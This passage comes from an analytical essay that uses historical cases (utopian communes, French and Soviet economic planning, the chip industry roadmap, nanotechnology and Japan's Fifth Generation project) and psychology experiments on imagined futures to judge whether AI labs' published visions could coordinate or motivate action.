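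Former members who cared about other parts of the doctrine had less success. During the revolution of 1848, Hippolyte Carnot, briefly the minister responsible for education, planned a national school for administrators that never functioned, and women from the movement campaigned for political rights they didn't get. Ohio University's *Saint-Simonians* concludes that the republic failed the educators and feminists, while the businessmen triumphed with Louis-Napoleon's coup in 1851. Rich investors had a reason to pay for the railways, but much less reason to pay for the rest of the doctrine.

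### Communities that tried to live the plan

Robert Owen, who had made a fortune from cotton mills, bought the town of New Harmony, Indiana, with his own money in 1825. He wanted to show that people could live well by sharing property and work. He let in almost anyone, and some 800 or more people came. Too few had the skills the town needed, and residents argued about how to reward work and who should own what. They adopted one constitution after another and split into smaller communities. The experiment was over by 1827 and had cost Owen much of his fortune.

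New Harmony passes four of the tests easily. Owen spent heavily to carry out his own published ideas, so it is clear how they led to action. It also allows an unusually good comparison, because the previous owners, a celibate German religious group called the Harmony Society, had shared their property too and had built a prosperous town on the same land before choosing to move. Their society lasted about a century. Owen's plan plainly changed what he and his followers did, but it didn't produce a society that worked.

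Charles Fourier, a French contemporary of Owen, proposed communities of about 1,600 people who would rotate among jobs they enjoyed. His American followers founded about thirty of these "phalanxes", mostly in the 1840s. Nearly all were short of money and far smaller than he had proposed, and most closed within about three years. The longest-lasting, the North American Phalanx in New Jersey, survived a little over a decade and broke up after a fire destroyed its mill.

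In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 nineteenth-century American communities to find out why some lasted. She counted those that survived for 25 years as successes. The successful ones tended to have more "commitment mechanisms", such as sharing income, worshipping together, or giving up alcohol or sex. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) summarises critics who point out that her method counted mechanisms without measuring their strength, so a community that practised celibacy for only part of its history got the same score as one that always did.

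Religion seemed to help communes last. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 communes operating between 1776 and 1900, in which 63% of the religious communes lasted ten years but only 17% of the secular ones did. One explanation is that members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest doesn't disprove the promise. Owen promised his followers a better life in Indiana, and they could see within months that they weren't getting it.

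Another explanation is that religious communes could use strict rules, such as requiring members to hand over all their possessions or wear a uniform, to deter people who wanted the benefits without doing the work. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that those that demanded the most of their members lasted longest. But Wilson, in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, reports that the relationship disappeared when the analysis covered only secular communes, so stricter rules might not have saved New Harmony. *The Success of American Communes* supports the general idea that commitment helps, but also found that communes could improve their chances by making some concessions to self-interest.

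Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. Size, age and who owned the land were all related to survival, and after controlling for these and other features, the researchers found that religion had no significant direct effect. Religion may have mattered less in recent times, or earlier researchers may have overstated its effect by leaving out other factors.

Survival is a poor measure of influence. A commune that limits contact with outsiders may keep its members for generations without changing anyone else's life. Rubin and colleagues argue that communities should be judged by their own aims. In their survey of 215 present-day communities, the way a community made decisions was the best predictor of whether it reported making progress.

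### What the lasting institutions had in common

| Vision | Smallest useful unit | Organisation | Main funder | Help from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellamy | A nation, or a city service | Clubs, for about eight years | Bellamy and subscribers | From some cities |
| Howard | One town | An association that outlived him | Investors, then government | Strong after 1945 |
| Saint-Simonians | One railway or bank | Personal ties after 1832 | Bankers and savers | Strong after 1851 |
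| Owen | One village | Repeatedly reorganised | Owen | Little |
| Fourierists | One community | Separate local groups | Members and shareholders | Little |

Howard's plan was small enough to start. It needed one estate and some investors, whereas Bellamy's economy required the consent of a whole country. (Karl Popper later made a general case for reforms small enough to correct.) But Owen and the Fourierists also started small, and that only showed sooner that their plans weren't working.

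An organisation mattered most when the wait was long. Howard's association still had people ready to sit on a government committee almost half a century after his book appeared. Bellamy's clubs had merged into a party with a broader programme, and when that party declined, no separate body was left to press for Bellamy's own programme.

Funders made the larger projects possible, but they also decided which parts to build. Letchworth's leaders gave up residents' control to attract investors, and the government kept ownership of the towns it paid for. Owen was spending his own money, so nobody forced him to compromise, but he ran out of money and patience before the community could support itself.

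These cases suggest that promises of access to AI are more likely to be fulfilled than promises of shared ownership. Shared ownership, like Howard's common land, requires somebody to give up income or control. Howard's supporters campaigned for decades and won a major Act of Parliament, but they still didn't get common ownership.

### The forgotten utopias

These visions may be famous partly because something came of them, while a much larger number of utopian books may have been forgotten. This is a serious problem for any list of what successful visions have in common. Suppose 1,000 authors published utopias, 100 of them had both an organisation and a funder, and five of those 100 left lasting institutions. A historian who studied only the five would find that every one had an organisation and a funder, even though 95% of the visions with those advantages had failed.

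The research on communes partly avoids this problem because it includes failures, but its lists are incomplete. Even for modern communes, Bader and colleagues could not at first establish what had happened to 151 of the 550 in their database, and they cite an estimate that another 700 had refused to be listed in the directory they used. *Paradise Lost* covers American communes from 1609 to 1965, but a seventeenth-century group that broke up after one winter is less likely to have left records than one that lasted for decades. There is no comparable list of utopian books that also tracks what their readers did.

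Comparisons within a single case are less vulnerable to the bias of studying only famous examples. The two owners of New Harmony had the same land, and Howard's movement asked for new towns under two very different governments. Such comparisons help explain why a particular plan succeeded or failed, but they can't show how often a new vision will have any lasting effect. The true rate must be far lower than the famous examples suggest. Forgotten books may also have occasionally influenced a law without anyone recording the connection, for example if a book sold 300 copies and a future minister read one of them.

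## Did national plans and technology roadmaps coordinate the people they addressed?

A national plan's influence is easier to check than a utopian novel's, because a plan gives figures for particular years and officials record what happened. Plans also contain more information about what other people are likely to do. A steelmaker would find little it could use in a novel like *Looking Backward*, but it can use a plan's forecast of how much steel other industries will want in three years.

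### French planning by persuasion

After the Second World War, France tried to steer its economy partly through such forecasts. In this approach, which economists call indicative planning, the state publishes shared targets and forecasts and relies on persuasion and incentives more than commands. In January 1946 the government set up a General Planning Commissariat under Jean Monnet, who had helped to organise Allied war supplies. Its first plan began in 1947 and concentrated on coal, electricity, steel, cement, farm machinery and transport.

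*French Planning* (Kindleberger, 1967) describes how the Commissariat first agreed an overall growth rate with the Treasury, chosen from options such as 3%, 4.5% and 6%. Commissions of employers, workers and civil servants then estimated what that rate would require of their industry. Other commissions checked whether there would be enough labour and finance, and the figures went back and forth until they were consistent. By the 1960s this took at least three years. The Commissariat had only about 35 professional staff, but some 3,000 people served on the commissions and working parties for the Fourth Plan, which ran from 1962 to 1965. The trade unions mostly kept their distance to preserve their freedom of action.

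Monnet blamed France's weak prewar economy on businessmen who expected little growth and so invested too little. This problem is a version of the stag hunt. A steelmaker will build a new mill if it expects carmakers and builders to expand, and they will expand if they expect to find steel. If they all help write the same forecast, each has some reason to expect the others to act on it. Pierre Massé, who later ran the Commissariat, hoped that people who had agreed to a plan would also feel bound to carry it out. The plan gave figures for whole industries, but it gave companies no orders and left them to decide who would build what.

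The politicians who approved the first plan agreed on much less than their votes suggest. *The creation of the Monnet Plan, 1945-46* (Brunet, 2018) reconstructs from French archives how Monnet won them over. The Communists had come first in the election of October 1945, and Charles de Gaulle, who led the provisional government, had given them the economic ministries because he thought these mattered less than defence or foreign affairs. Monnet proposed to put the Commissariat outside every ministry, which took the plan away from a Communist minister, and he told de Gaulle that without modernisation France would become a "second-rate power". He offered the Communists a strong voice for workers on the commissions and promised that the Commissariat would close after six months. François Billoux, the Communist economy minister, said he supported the Commissariat because it was temporary, but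 it lasted for sixty years.

Monnet needed American money too. The Commissariat published its first statistical review in English as well as French, for Congress, and the United States later required countries that wanted Marshall Plan aid to explain how they would use it. So the Monnet Plan was partly a request for American aid. It could still have guided French firms, but France would have produced some kind of plan anyway because it needed the aid.

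### Forecasts and credit

The French plans' forecasts were often wrong. The First Plan underestimated demand for electricity, which should have been one of the easiest things to predict. Under the Second Plan, industry reached four-year targets in two years, but the boom pushed up prices and imports, and by 1957 France had almost no foreign reserves left. The Third Plan aimed for growth of 5% a year, but growth slowed to 1%. It also allowed six years to bring France's foreign payments back into balance, but this took only nine months after the government devalued the franc and cut spending in December 1958.

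An inaccurate forecast can still influence people. *Against implementation*, an article on planning theory, distinguishes between judging a plan by whether the results match it and judging it by whether people use it when they make later decisions. French planning does better on the second test. Lecture notes from Baylor University, *France*, report that more than half of the country's large firms said the plan's forecasts had significantly affected their investment decisions. Firms might exaggerate this to please officials, but it is fairly direct evidence that the forecasts influenced decisions. Kindleberger thought the meetings had more effect than the numbers. He compared the meetings to a "revivalist prayer meeting" at which businessmen acquired faith that expansion was inevitable.

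Many of those businessmen also needed money that the state controlled. The government accounted for as much as half of gross investment, and it had nationalised the largest commercial banks. Steel companies got capital on condition that they merged. Public funds and bank credit paid for 61% of the steel industry's investment under the First Plan but 11% under the Third. Kindleberger found that the planners' power over private business weakened as firms relied more on their own profits. When the planners tried to slow expansion in some industries, businessmen ignored them and didn't seem to suffer for it.

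Eric Monnet's *Financing a planned economy* (2011) treats credit as central to French planning. Banks had to register their loans with the central bank, the Banque de France, and Monnet used these records to study lending to 49 sectors. In his later book, *Controlling Credit*, he argues that the Banque de France helped the economy grow by encouraging loans to priority activities as well as by stabilising inflation. If he is right, some of the growth that admirers of French planning credited to shared forecasts came from cheap or easily available loans.

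Britain's National Plan of 1965 is a rough test of what a plan achieves without control of credit. It forecast growth of 25% by 1970 and relied mainly on persuasion. A currency crisis forced the government to abandon it within a year, so it might have failed even with French-style control of credit. West Germany grew quickly without a comparable plan. Kindleberger concluded that planning and growth had gone together in France, but that nobody could establish whether one had caused the other.

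In *French planning and industrial policy*, Estrin and Holmes (1983) judged French planning's contribution to industrial policy and performance "highly significant until the mid 1960s" and found that it declined afterwards. In 1946 almost everyone could see that France needed coal, power stations and railways. Twenty years later people disagreed about how to divide income and whether to spend it on private or public goods, and no forecast could settle those disagreements. Trade within the new European Common Market also made French firms depend more on foreign customers and rivals who had taken no part in the plan.

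A popular target can make coordination worse if nobody specifies how much each participant should do. Japan announced in 1960 that it would double its industrial capacity by 1970. According to Kindleberger, fiercely competitive firms each responded by doubling their own capacity in a single year, which caused serious inflation. He saw the opposite danger in France, where firms might have used the commissions to agree on fixed market shares, but he thought competition from imports had helped prevent this.

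### Soviet plans

Soviet managers had to follow orders, so it mattered much less whether they believed the forecasts. But the five-year plans had little role in the daily running of factories. Officials controlled factories through annual, quarterly and monthly plans, which they often changed as shortages appeared. The economist Eugène Zaleski compared targets with outcomes from 1928 to 1952 in the most thorough study of its kind. According to Markevich and Gregory, he concluded that the economy was not really "planned" at all, because state and party officials allocated resources case by case after adopting the plan.

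Many of the figures were never serious forecasts. *Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* describes how party leaders pressed planners to include numbers the planners didn't believe. Stanislav Strumilin, one of the planners, said his colleagues preferred to "stand for higher tempos rather than sit [in prison] for lower ones". Official statistics were unreliable, so Khanin made his own estimates of the first plan's results in *From realism to utopia* and found huge shortfalls on all the main targets. He also argues that Stalin's circle had enough information to know this. An impossible target was still useful to Stalin, because he could blame a shortfall on doubters and opponents.

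The Soviet Union industrialised roughly as planned. This passes the tests of timing and match, but the orders and the punishments for disobeying them explain it better than the published vision does. The same caution applies to any government that publishes a vision of an AI society and also controls the ministries, banks or companies that carry it out.

### The semiconductor roadmap

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his prediction to a doubling every two years. "Moore's law" was an extrapolation, and nothing obliged anyone to keep up with it. But Intel bought its machines and materials from other companies. A machine that prints finer lines on silicon is little use until somebody also sells a coating that can hold those lines and an instrument that can inspect them.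 Intel could keep to Moore's law only if its suppliers did too, and Moore and his associates promoted it throughout the industry as a timetable.

The American industry association turned the timetable into a formal roadmap in 1992. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports that hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on it, with a separate roadmap for each major chipmaking technology. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* says that companies and organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997, and that the roadmap extended up to 15 years ahead.

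Each edition had tables of what chips would require in a given year, such as how narrow their smallest features should be. A red entry marked a requirement that nobody knew how to meet in manufacturing. The industry called a column of these entries a "red brick wall", and suppliers and university researchers could see from it where a solution would be worth most. Gargini, who chaired the international roadmap, credits the method with removing several such walls. He is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is easy to believe, because a supplier that solved a red entry could expect customers to be ready for its product.

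Anyone with the right instruments could check the roadmap against chips on sale. The roadmap had a full revision every other year and smaller updates in between, so a missed date soon became obvious and everyone could adjust to the same new one. Such dates are far more useful to a firm deciding when to invest than Altman's "few thousand days". Rivals could still compete, because they shared a schedule for the equipment they all needed but kept their own chip designs secret. Nobody had to punish a firm that fell behind, because it lost sales anyway.

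It is less clear how much difference the roadmap made. The number of components on a chip had been doubling for 27 years before the first edition. In the mid-1990s the industry began introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology about every two years instead of every three. A useful roadmap might produce such a speed-up, but there were other causes. IEEE's *2023 IRDS Perspectives* (2023), a history published with the roadmap's successor, notes that Intel went from launching a new microprocessor every four years in the 1980s to launching one every year. It also credits Sematech, a research consortium that helped to rebuild America's equipment suppliers, with an important role. The National Research Council volume similarly warns that using Moore's law to explain the American economic recovery of the late 1990s "may obscure more than it illuminates".

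The chip roadmap is probably as good an example as any of a published document coordinating firms, but those firms already wanted to go in the direction it set. They made money by shrinking chips, and their main worry was that a supplier would be late. Intel, which had promoted the timetable most, gained a good deal from it, much as player A gained from heads in Schelling's experiment. A document that asks AI labs to hold back would lack these advantages, and French businessmen ignored their planners when asked to slow down.

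### Drexler's nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. A 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman about "maneuvering things atom by atom" inspired him. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote the idea, describes the goal as general-purpose, high-throughput manufacturing with atomic precision. Drexler expected the technology to bring great abundance, and great dangers if people abused it.

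On 21 January 2000, President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in a speech at Caltech, where Feynman had given his talk. Lane and Kalil (2005), who both worked on science and technology policy in Clinton's White House, recall that he proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million in one year. The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* reports that the historian Patrick McCray later estimated the total would approach $25 billion by the time President Obama left office.

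Almost none of the programme's federal money went to molecular manufacturing, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. It went to new materials, better catalysts, smaller electronics and other research at a very small scale. Senators had talked about building things atom by atom when they debated the programme, and The New Atlantis argued in 2005 that Congress had clearly wanted to fund at least some research on molecular manufacturing. A later article there said that none of the money had gone to it, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had recommended in 2006.

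Drexler (2004) argues in *Nanotechnology* that his vision made the word "nanotechnology" exciting, and that researchers in many fields then widened its meaning to cover any technology with nanoscale features, so that their existing work qualified. Once they had the funding, he says, they had a reason to dismiss his original idea, because they feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their grants. There was also a scientific dispute. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who championed the initiative, argued that the machines Drexler described could not work. A funder who agreed with Smalley would have had good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

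The vision may also have mattered less than Drexler thinks. Gallo (2009), in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, traces the programme to habits that the National Science Foundation developed from 1950 onwards. The agency started out politically weak and learned to win support by promising that basic science would benefit society and by funding facilities for many researchers. On this account, the agency would have found another exciting label for a similar programme without Drexler's vision.

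The initiative passes the timing test, and politicians' language suggests that Drexler's ideas reached them, but it does not match the part of his vision that was distinctively his. Howard's admirers similarly left out the common ownership he proposed, though they did build his towns. A writer who makes "superintelligence" sound wonderful may likewise help to raise money for whatever researchers and companies can fit under that name.

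### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, more than thirty years before Society 5.0, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to pursue another vision of intelligent machines serving the economy and society. The project aimed to leap past existing computers by building machines that could reason with knowledge. The ministry also hoped to refute the charge that Japan only exploited ideas from abroad, and planned to share the results internationally.

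The Fifth Generation project had a central institute in Tokyo, ICOT, staffed by researchers on loan from the big computer manufacturers. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them, and built special hardware to run such programs on many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the workforce at about 100 young engineers. The encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* covers two more years and gives a slightly higher cost in yen, but only $320 million because it uses a different exchange rate.

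Foreign computer scientists who evaluated the work in 1992 found technical achievements. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the large gains in speed from parallel processing. Some of these evaluators were close to the project. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, explained that he had visited the institute and then held its first grant for visitors from the US National Science Foundation. Few people outside research used the machines. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that special hardware for logic programs had little chance in the market, and work in the area slowed after the project closed.

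Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered drafting the plan more valuable than anything that followed. Japan had brought its leading experts together, gathered the best information from abroad, built a consensus about the future and passed it on to industry. People praised the French commissions in similar terms. But a consensus among experts can be wrong, and this one committed the institute to a style of computing that soon lost out in the market.

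Japan's plan had its clearest effect on governments and companies it wasn't written to persuade. Within a few years the United States had the Strategic Computing Initiative and a research consortium called MCC, Britain had the Alvey programme, and the European Community had ESPRIT. Three European computer makers, ICL, Bull and Siemens, opened a joint research centre in Munich. British officials set up the committee that proposed Alvey after a delegation returned from the Tokyo conference where Japan had presented its plans, so the plan can be linked to a government spending decision. But researchers in these countries had wanted more funding for years, and Japan's announcement gave them an excellent argument for it.

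Fear that Japan would get there first was enough to make these governments act, whether or not they shared its hopes for society. A lab that publishes an inspiring account of what it is about to build could have the same effect on its rivals, whatever the account says about cooperation.

### Popper, Scott and plans that can change

Some critics think that a detailed picture of a good society is dangerous when people follow it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted the "utopian engineer", who first decides what the ideal society looks like and then rebuilds the existing one to match, with the "piecemeal engineer", who looks for the worst problems and tries to fix them one at a time.

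Popper thought that because people disagree about the ideal society and there is no scientific way to settle the disagreement, those who want to build one version will end up using force against those who want another. Building it would also take decades. Many people would suffer in the meantime, and the planners would have to ignore most complaints to finish, including complaints about real mistakes. They might lose faith in the ideal before they reached it. If they changed everything at once, they also couldn't tell which change had caused which result, so they would learn very little. With a single reform, such as a new health insurance scheme, a government can see what went wrong and amend the law.

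Popper still favored political action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted politics to adopt the critical spirit of natural science, with every policy open to question. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, begins a chapter on piecemeal engineering with Popper's advice that "instead of posing as prophets we must become the makers of our fate."

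In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist and anthropologist James Scott studied what happened when states tried to remake society. His cases include Soviet collective farms, the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers and the planned city of Brasília. Officials can't see all the detail of how people farm or live, so they prefer arrangements that are easy to map and count, such as straight streets or single-crop fields. These simplifications leave out practical local knowledge that people can't easily write down. Scott called the confidence that experts can redesign society from above "high modernism". *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) sums this up as using theories of the future to remake the present. Scott thought high modernism led to disaster when an authoritarian state had the power to impose its design and civil society was too weak to resist.

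DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, admired Scott's book but pointed out that economists of the Austrian school had long made a similar case against central planning. Others have applied Scott's argument beyond the state. *High Modernism made our world* applies it to Facebook's attempt to use algorithms to build a world of shared connections, as an example of how a company can also plan other people's lives from a distance.

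Jean Monnet is an odd fit for Scott's list of high modernists, which also includes Lenin and Saint-Simon. Monnet's commissions brought in people who knew their industries, and firms could ignore the plans, as they did when the planners wanted them to slow down. When the Third Plan went off course, the government replaced its last two years with an interim plan. Massé later added "warning lights" to the Fifth Plan, levels of inflation or unemployment at which the government would reconsider its policy. *Uncertainty and Planning* (2024) treats his efforts to update planning as a response to its growing difficulties. The chip roadmap was even easier to correct. Popper's and Scott's objections apply much more strongly to Soviet planning, where planners could go to prison for an honest forecast.

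But a plan helps people coordinate because they expect others to follow it, and they will expect this less if its figures keep changing. The roadmap avoided this problem because changing an entry for fifteen years ahead did not disrupt anyone's orders for next year. Not every problem can be solved piece by piece, either. Some of Popper's critics argue that eight billion people living unsustainably need larger changes than he would have allowed.

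Most of the AI labs' visions require so little of their readers that Popper's criticism hardly applies to them. *AI 2040* is closer to what worried him, since it would have two governments reorganise an entire industry and later much of the economy. The plan does allow years for finding mistakes before anyone builds a stronger system. But once AI systems have the final say over nuclear weapons, people might not be able to take that power back.

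## What do experiments show about imagined futures and the will to act?

Psychologists can test the effects of imagining a better society on a small scale by randomly choosing which volunteers do so and comparing them with volunteers who don't. The two groups should be alike on average, so a difference between them afterwards probably comes from the task. This comparison is much cleaner than a historical one, because we can't observe what postwar France would have done without its plans. But the volunteers spend only a few minutes on the task and rarely decide anything that matters to them.

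### Imagining an ideal society

The sociologist Ruth Levitas proposed that utopias can make people want to change their society, make them more critical of it, or give them a daydream to escape into. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested all three possibilities in *Functions of Utopia*. They first surveyed 341 people in the United States and Britain. Those who thought more often and more favourably about ideal societies were more willing to work for change, but they also found escapist daydreams more appealing. This survey can't show whether utopian thinking caused either tendency.

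In their second study, 201 Americans recruited online either described their own ideal society or went straight to the questions. The first group was more willing to do things like volunteer, donate or talk to friends about the need for change, averaging 4.76 out of 7 against 4.34. That difference of 0.34 standard deviations puts the average person in the first group ahead of about 63% of the second. The effects on criticism were somewhat larger, with the first group less satisfied with their society (by 0.45 standard deviations) and less inclined to think it fair (by 0.50). The first group was no more drawn to escapism than the second.

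The third study looked at mental contrasting, which means imagining a desired future and then comparing it with the present. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen had found that people pursue personal goals harder when they imagine the future first. Of 197 participants, those who described a utopia and then their own society were more willing to act than those who wrote only about the present. Participants who described their own society before the utopia were not more willing to act than the present-only group.

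In an experiment by Fernando and colleagues, participants who described only a utopia were just as willing to act as those who went on to compare it with the present. The researchers still concluded that this comparison, called mental contrasting, explains why utopias motivate people. They suggest that people who picture an ideal society make the comparison without being told to. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the comparison makes no difference.

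The size of the effect is also uncertain. Pooling all three studies gives 0.66 standard deviations for willingness to act, but this includes the correlations from the survey, and the second study found about half as much. The researchers calculated that the two experiments had only a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. Studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

### A green city and a technological one

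The participants in those experiments invented their own utopias, whereas a vision document offers readers someone else's. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues came closer to this in *Greens or space invaders*, where they gave people a short description of a future city and asked them to imagine living there. The green city had clean energy, plentiful wildlife and "just enough to share". The technological city, which closely resembles the abundance Altman predicts, had "immense energy sources", robots that met almost every need, and material wealth for everyone.

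In the first study, with 124 people, reading about either city didn't make participants significantly more willing to change society than describing an ordinary day did. But among those who read about the green city, people who liked it more were more willing to change society. They were also more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. Liking the technological city wasn't associated with either. The researchers treat this as evidence that a green utopia motivates people who like it, but they couldn't assign people at random to like it. Someone who already cares about nature will probably like the green city and donate to the Sierra Club anyway.

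The second study, with 288 people, gives better evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to do things like sign an environmental petition in the next year. The average was 4.05 out of 7 after reading about the green city, 3.27 after the technological city and 3.35 after describing an ordinary day. Readers of the green description were also more confident that ordinary people could help bring that society about (5.12 against 4.43). This belief, which the researchers call participative efficacy, partly explained why the green city made people care more about protecting the environment.

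Environmental petitions are an unfair test of a technological utopia. The researchers also asked how much people wanted to improve the economy, and the technological city made no significant difference to that either. They concede that they might have found an effect if they had offered a chance to donate to scientific research. They think technological utopias are less motivating because people expect technology to advance anyway and see no part for themselves in it. That describes most people who read Altman's essays, but not AI researchers. If motivation depends on participative efficacy, a vision of technological abundance should motivate engineers more than it motivates voters.

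Readers also differ in the society they want. *Utopianism and Politics* (Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, *Journal of Social and Political Psychology*, 2025) combined seven surveys of 1,413 people to find out whether utopian thinking is mainly left-wing. In the United States, it was slightly more common at both political extremes than in the centre. In Australia, it was more common on the left, although the later surveys showed a small rise on the right. The surveys didn't measure action, and politics explained little of the variation in utopian thinking. Still, an essay that inspired Americans at both extremes to work for their own ideal societies might set them against each other.

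### Hope and fear about the climate

In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked Americans who accepted that humans contribute to climate change to imagine a future in which the world had dealt with the problem, or one in which it hadn't. Participants chose three pictures that fitted this future and wrote about it for at least three minutes. They then rated their intentions to protest, donate, sign petitions or use less energy.

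In the first study, with 413 people, those who imagined the good future averaged 4.01 out of 7, compared with 3.63 for those who did no task. Imagining the bad future had no significant effect. For the second study, with 440 people, the researchers registered their main predictions in advance and added a group who wrote about the present state of the climate. This time, people who imagined the good future averaged 3.62, not reliably different from the 3.35 of those who did no task. Those who imagined the bad future averaged 3.96, and those who wrote about the present averaged 3.93.

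So a few minutes of thinking about the climate may be enough to raise people's intentions, whether or not they imagine a better world. This casts some doubt on the first study and the 2018 experiment, because the comparison groups in both did no writing.

The researchers' explanation is that a good future gives people more hope but also less fear, and that these changes cancel out. In the second study, people's intentions correlated much more strongly with fear (0.48) than with hope (0.18). Amodei may be right that people need something to rally around, but this result suggests that a reassuring vision could also make them less inclined to act.

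The average scores for willingness to act show uneven results. The experiments used different questions, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | People | After imagining a good society | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and colleagues, own utopia | 201 | 4.76 | 4.34 (no task) |
| Fernando and colleagues, two cities, first study | 124 | 5.13 green, 5.08 technological | 4.73 (ordinary day) |
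| Fernando and colleagues, two cities, second study | 288 | 4.05 green, 3.27 technological | 3.35 (ordinary day) |
| Daysh and colleagues, first study | 413 | 4.01 | 3.63 (no task) |
| Daysh and colleagues, second study | 440 | 3.62 | 3.35 (no task), 3.93 (present climate) |

### Experiments that found little

The largest set of similar experiments is easy to miss because its data were reused for another purpose. *What could be?* (Lizzio‐Wilson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) uses data from four experiments on economic inequality, climate change and gun laws, with 1,078 people in total. The experiments originally tested whether imagining an ideal future changes people's attitudes and intentions to act, and one of them tested mental contrasting. The researchers report "few significant effects". They then sorted the 509 people who had imagined an ideal future by how they rated it.

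About 72% of the people asked to imagine a utopia described a future they considered desirable, good for society and possible. The other 28% described something they didn't find especially desirable. The first group intended to do more for their cause than the two other groups did (4.31 out of 7, against 3.45 and 3.26), but this may be because committed supporters find it easier to imagine success.

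Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues also mention an experiment by Bird and others in which utopian thinking made supporters of climate justice feel less exhausted but no more inclined to act. That looks like the escape Levitas described, although the relief might help activists keep going longer.

Papers in this field don't always mention such disappointing results when they cite earlier work. *From imagination to activism*, for example, cites the experiments by Daysh and colleagues as showing that a climate-friendly utopia raises intentions both directly and through hope. The first experiment did show this, but the preregistered second one found no direct effect. The paper also cites research in which reading about a society without fossil fuels motivated people to act for the environment, and a study in which people who could more easily imagine a sustainable world were more likely to write to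 an environment ministry. The research on reading is closer to what a vision document does than the ministry study, which found another correlation.

More vivid writing doesn't necessarily help. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave 1,654 American parents descriptions of two possible climates in 2050, one after strong policies and one after weak ones. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters written by AI, either from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations, but support for climate policies differed from the report group's by no more than 0.05 points. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did was three or four percentage points higher among those who read letters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.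 The letters also made the better future seem less likely.

All the parents read about both futures, so this experiment tested the style of a vision, not whether having one matters. The researchers also excluded anyone who hadn't opened both scenarios. Many more people remained in the report group (659) than in either letter group (515 and 480), so the groups may no longer have been alike.

### Fantasies that sap energy

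Oettingen's earlier research gives a reason to expect some visions to backfire. In *Positive Fantasies about Idealized Futures Sap Energy* (2011), Heather Barry Kappes and Oettingen reported four experiments in which people imagined something going well for them. Afterwards they had less energy, measured partly by blood pressure, than people who had imagined it going badly, questioned whether it would happen, or thought about something neutral. In the last experiment, people who fantasised about a good week ahead got less done that week. The explanation is that people who have already enjoyed success in their imagination feel less need to work for it.

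The 2018 utopia experiments by Fernando and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they asked what people would like to do, while Kappes and Oettingen measured energy and, in one case, what people achieved. Someone could finish a pleasant essay about the future with better intentions and less energy to carry them out. A private success is also easier to enjoy in advance than a just society, because it is hard to imagine a just society without noticing what is wrong with the present one.

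If Oettingen is right, a vision should work better when it also makes readers think about the obstacles. *AI 2040* does this at length, and "The Intelligence Age" does it much less. But researchers have mostly tested mental contrasting on goals that people can reach largely by themselves, like getting better grades or losing weight. A lab manager who thinks clearly about the obstacles to a slowdown may correctly decide that it isn't worth attempting alone.

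### Leaders' visions and ethics codes

Research on organisations comes closer to what happens inside an AI lab. In *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future* (2014), Andrew Carton, Chad Murphy and Jonathan Clark predicted that groups would perform best when their leader described the future in vivid images and named only a few values. Employees can interpret an abstract goal like "excellence" in many ways, but an image gives them all roughly the same picture. This is close to Schelling's idea of a focal point.

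The researchers expected a vivid vision to improve performance when it came with only a few values. They found this pattern in records from 151 hospitals and in an experiment in which 62 groups of full-time employees designed a toy. Some groups read that the company's toys would make wide-eyed children laugh and proud parents smile, while others read a more abstract version about customers enjoying the toys. Groups that read the vivid version with only a few values did better work, which the researchers attributed to a shared sense of purpose that helped members coordinate.

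This gives some support to the idea that a vision can help people work together, but the people in each group already had the same task and no reason to compete with one another. Amodei's detailed predictions about curing disease might give Anthropic's staff a similar shared picture. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the predictions would lead OpenAI's staff to coordinate with Anthropic's.

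Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) found that explicitly telling people to consider an ethics code made no detectable difference to their answers about ethical decisions at work. They gave 11 short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. An ethics code might be expected to have a stronger effect than an essay, because it tells people directly how to behave.

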